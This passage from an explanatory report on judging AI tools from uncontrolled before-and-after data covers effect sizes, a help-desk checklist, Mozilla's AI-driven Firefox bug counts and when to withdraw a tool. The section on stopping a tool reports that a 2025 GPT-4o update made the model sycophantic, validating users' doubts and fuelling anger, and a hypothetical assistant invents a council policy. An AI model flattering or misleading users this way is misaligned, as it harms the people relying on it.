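Tenfold effects are rare even in medicine. *US Food and Drug Administration Approvals of Drugs and Devices* (Razavi, Glasziou and colleagues, 2019) examined 677 applications under two of the agency's special programmes. The agency approved 68 of these treatments on non-randomised evidence, and only 9 of the 68 had a relative risk of 10 or more. Treatments for which it requested no further trials had larger effects on average, but Razavi and colleagues found no clear effect size above which it stopped requesting them. A later preprint with almost the same title as the 2007 article, *When are randomized trials unnecessary?*, combines 134 American and European approvals and suggests that a tenfold difference is the working benchmark. That benchmark describes what regulators accept, but doesn't prove that they are right to accept it.

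Most measured effects of AI tools are much smaller than tenfold. The better of UCLA's two scribes, Penda's AI Consult and Microsoft's Copilot CLI changed their main outcomes by about 10% to 25%, and even METR's comparison of a newer model with an older one gave a 1.8-fold speed-up. Apparent effects in this range, ratios between 1.1 and 2, misled doctors about hormone replacement therapy and beta carotene. A tool is more likely to have a tenfold effect when it does work that people hardly did before, such as searching millions of lines of old code for subtle flaws.

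A smaller effect can still be convincing if the outcome hardly changes on its own. Semrau, Aidelsburger and Israel (2023), in *Common misunderstandings of evidence-based medicine*, argue that a control group adds nothing when its outcome is certain, for instance when almost all patients would soon die without treatment. The article lists ZOLL among its affiliations, and ZOLL sells defibrillators and so has an interest in this argument, but the logic is sound. In the notation used for bias, N is known and doesn't need to be estimated.

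Glasziou and colleagues rank medical conditions from most to least predictable: stable, progressive, spontaneously remitting, fluctuating, episodic, and finally events that may or may not happen, such as a stroke. An analyst can place a workplace outcome on a similar scale before choosing a study design. The time a routine calculation takes may be stable, help-desk closing times fluctuate, and a data breach is an event that may never happen.

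At the Antwerp pathology laboratory, turnaround time changed more within the baseline year than it improved afterwards. The number of extra stains per case, however, fell seven times as much in the first quarter with the AI tool as it had changed during the baseline year. That fall is fairly convincing evidence of an effect, even though the effect was far smaller than tenfold. But two baseline figures are weak evidence that an outcome was steady.

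### A test before acting

Seven conditions make an uncontrolled result safer to act on. The table shows how they apply to the council's help desk, where the average time to close a request fell from 30 to 24 minutes.

| Condition | What the council should find |
|---|---|
| The effect is large compared with usual drift | A 6-minute fall is well outside the changes between earlier pairs of periods |
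| The change is sudden and has a date | Closing times drop in March and not in January, apart from a short learning period |
| The baseline is stable | No trend over the earlier records, and no backlog just before the assistant arrived |
| The tool does not write the outcome | The ticketing system records the times in the same way throughout, and employees reopen no more tickets than before |
| Everyone switched at once | The figures cover all staff and all tickets, whether or not anyone used the assistant |
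| Nothing else changed | A dated log shows no new password rules, software or staff that month |
| The decision is cheap and reversible | The council can cancel the licence at a month's notice |

The fifth condition guards against selection and is not advice on how to introduce a tool. A council that can still stagger the start dates should do so, because comparing users and non-users over the same period gives stronger evidence than a before-and-after study that meets all seven conditions.

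Some of these conditions matter more than others. If the organisation changes what it counts, even a large effect can't make the comparison valid. A simultaneous change is less serious if the analyst can put an upper limit on its effect. Baseline problems are more serious than they look, since a bad spell before the lottery gave the Oregon time-series estimate the wrong sign. The last condition doesn't make the estimate more accurate, but it reduces the harm if the estimate is wrong.

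For the decision, the important quantity is the amount of background change that would reverse it:

background change that reverses the decision = measured change − smallest effect worth paying for

Suppose a licence costs £40 a month per member of staff, an hour of staff time costs £20, and each person closes 200 tickets a month. The licence pays for itself if it saves two hours a month, or 0.6 minutes a ticket. Keeping the assistant is therefore the wrong decision only if more than 5.4 minutes of the 6-minute fall in time per ticket would have happened without it.

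The council can then compare the 5.4 minutes with the changes between pairs of periods before the tool arrived. If those ranged from a 3-minute fall to a 2-minute rise, similar drift would leave a saving of 3 to 8 minutes. Renewing the licence for another few months would be reasonable, although the council should report the range and not the 6 minutes. The study would not support a ten-year contract or the loss of three jobs, because those decisions are hard to reverse and a saving of 3 minutes may not justify them. If falls of 6 minutes happened about one time in six before the tool arrived, the study would not support the renewal either.

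### A case that passes

Mozilla began using AI models at scale in 2026 to search Firefox for security bugs. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* reports 423 security bug fixes in April 2026. The monthly counts, transcribed by the developer Simon Willison, ranged from 17 to 31 between January 2025 and January 2026 and averaged about 22. The April total is about 19 times that average.

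Mozilla also gives the sources of the April fixes. The "pipeline" in the table is a system Mozilla built to run AI models on its code and have them produce a working test case for each suspected bug. Mozilla says the last three groups of internal discoveries were roughly equal, so their figures are approximate.

| Source of the bugs fixed in April 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, in Firefox 150 | 271 |
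| The same model, in other Firefox releases | about 37 |
| Other AI models in the pipeline | about 37 |
| Other internal methods, such as fuzzing (feeding a program malformed input until it crashes) | about 37 |
| People outside Mozilla | 41 |

If the pipeline had no effect, other causes must have raised the count from 22 to 423 in the same month. Fixes from other sources did rise to about 78, more than three times the earlier monthly total, and some of the outside reports may have come from people using AI. But that growth accounts for only about 56 of the 401 extra fixes, so an analyst who used 78 instead of 22 as the counterfactual would still conclude that the pipeline had added about 345.

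This case does not meet every condition. Mozilla improved its methods as the models improved, and more than 100 people contributed code to the effort. The 345 fixes are therefore the joint result of the models, the pipeline and much staff time, and a project that only bought access to a model should not expect the same. The tool also finds the bugs that Mozilla counts, so it helps produce the outcome being measured. That is less of a problem here than it would be for lines of code, because the pipeline discards suspected bugs it can't reproduce and engineers have to fix each bug.

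The evidence is clearly good enough for deciding to keep scanning the code, a decision that is easy to reverse, but the count does not show how much safer Firefox became. Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 bugs as high severity, but says that a single bug of that kind is usually not enough to compromise the browser. Some of the bugs were 15 or 20 years old, so the April figure partly reflects clearing a backlog and may not last.

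### A case that fails

The count had already risen to 61 in February and 76 in March, an average of 68.5 a month, or about three times the baseline. This increase is not ordinary variation, because none of the thirteen months before February had more than 31 fixes. Someone might conclude that Mozilla's pipeline had tripled the number of fixes even before April.

The rise is 47 fixes a month, so 47 extra fixes a month from other sources would account for all of it. In April, other sources supplied about 56 more fixes than the old baseline. The same number in February and March would have been enough, but nobody outside Mozilla can tell whether that happened, because the published breakdown covers only April. Mozilla does say that outside reports had increased sharply over the preceding months.

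The count had also probably begun to rise before the pipeline found anything, because Mozilla built the pipeline after fixing a first set of bugs that Anthropic had sent it in February. AI may well have caused much of the increase through reports from Anthropic and other outsiders, but that is different from the pipeline causing it. A breakdown by source for the two months, like the one for April, would be enough to show how much the pipeline contributed.

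### Stopping a tool on weaker evidence

Organisations often withdraw a tool on evidence that would not be enough to show that it works. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and on 28 April it began to withdraw the update. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI acknowledges that the update made the model too eager to please, even validating users' doubts and fuelling their anger. According to The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update*, the company released it because of positive test results, although some experts had raised concerns about the model's style. Three days are too short for a controlled study of such a model's effects on people, but OpenAI could easily return to an earlier version.

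Whether weaker evidence should be enough depends on the cost of each mistake. Suppose the council suspects that its assistant has started to draft unsafe security advice. Pausing the assistant for a month would waste £5,000 of staff time if it is sound, and keeping it for a month would cost £20,000 if it is harmful. If p is the probability that it is harmful, the council should pause it when:

p × 20,000 > (1 − p) × 5,000

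That is true when p is above 20%. The council would need to be far more confident before telling other councils that the assistant works, because they might spend money based on that claim.

The same calculation can remove the asymmetry, because pausing a good tool can also do harm. In the earlier sepsis example, the warnings prevented 20 cases but made the model look less accurate. A hospital that switched the model off because it seemed to be failing could expect 20 more cases in the next comparable period. If pausing a good tool does as much damage as keeping a bad one, the threshold is 50%, and suspected harm deserves no special treatment.

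False alarms also accumulate. If the council checks ten outcomes every week and investigates any that looks worse than it would in 95% of ordinary weeks, it should expect one false alarm every two weeks, or 26 a year. After a few months, staff will either ignore the alarms or stop relying on the assistant. If the council waits for the same outcome to look bad two weeks running, the expected number falls to about 1.3 a year, provided that the weeks are independent. Bad weeks tend to come together, so the real figure would be higher. Waiting also delays the investigation by a week, which is too long if someone could get seriously hurt. Choosing a few outcomes in advance also reduces false alarms, and stops an opponent of the tool from searching the records until something looks bad.

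Some harms can be traced to an AI tool without a baseline. Semrau and colleagues point out that a control group is also unnecessary for an event that can happen only with the treatment. If the assistant invents a council policy and a colleague sends it out, the draft proves that the error came from the assistant. But people make mistakes too, so to find out whether the desk now makes more mistakes overall, the council would still have to compare it with a desk where people write every reply themselves.

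An easy fix is another reason to act early. When the scribe pilot at UW Health left diagnosis codes without supporting evidence, staff could see the reason in the notes and didn't need a control group to justify trying a new template.

If the council switches the assistant off after an unusually bad fortnight, the next fortnight will probably be better anyway because of regression to the mean, so the assistant can look like the cause even when it wasn't. Unless the danger is serious enough to stop the tool for everyone, the council should switch it off for a randomly chosen half of the staff. If the outcome recovers equally in both halves, the assistant was probably not the cause.
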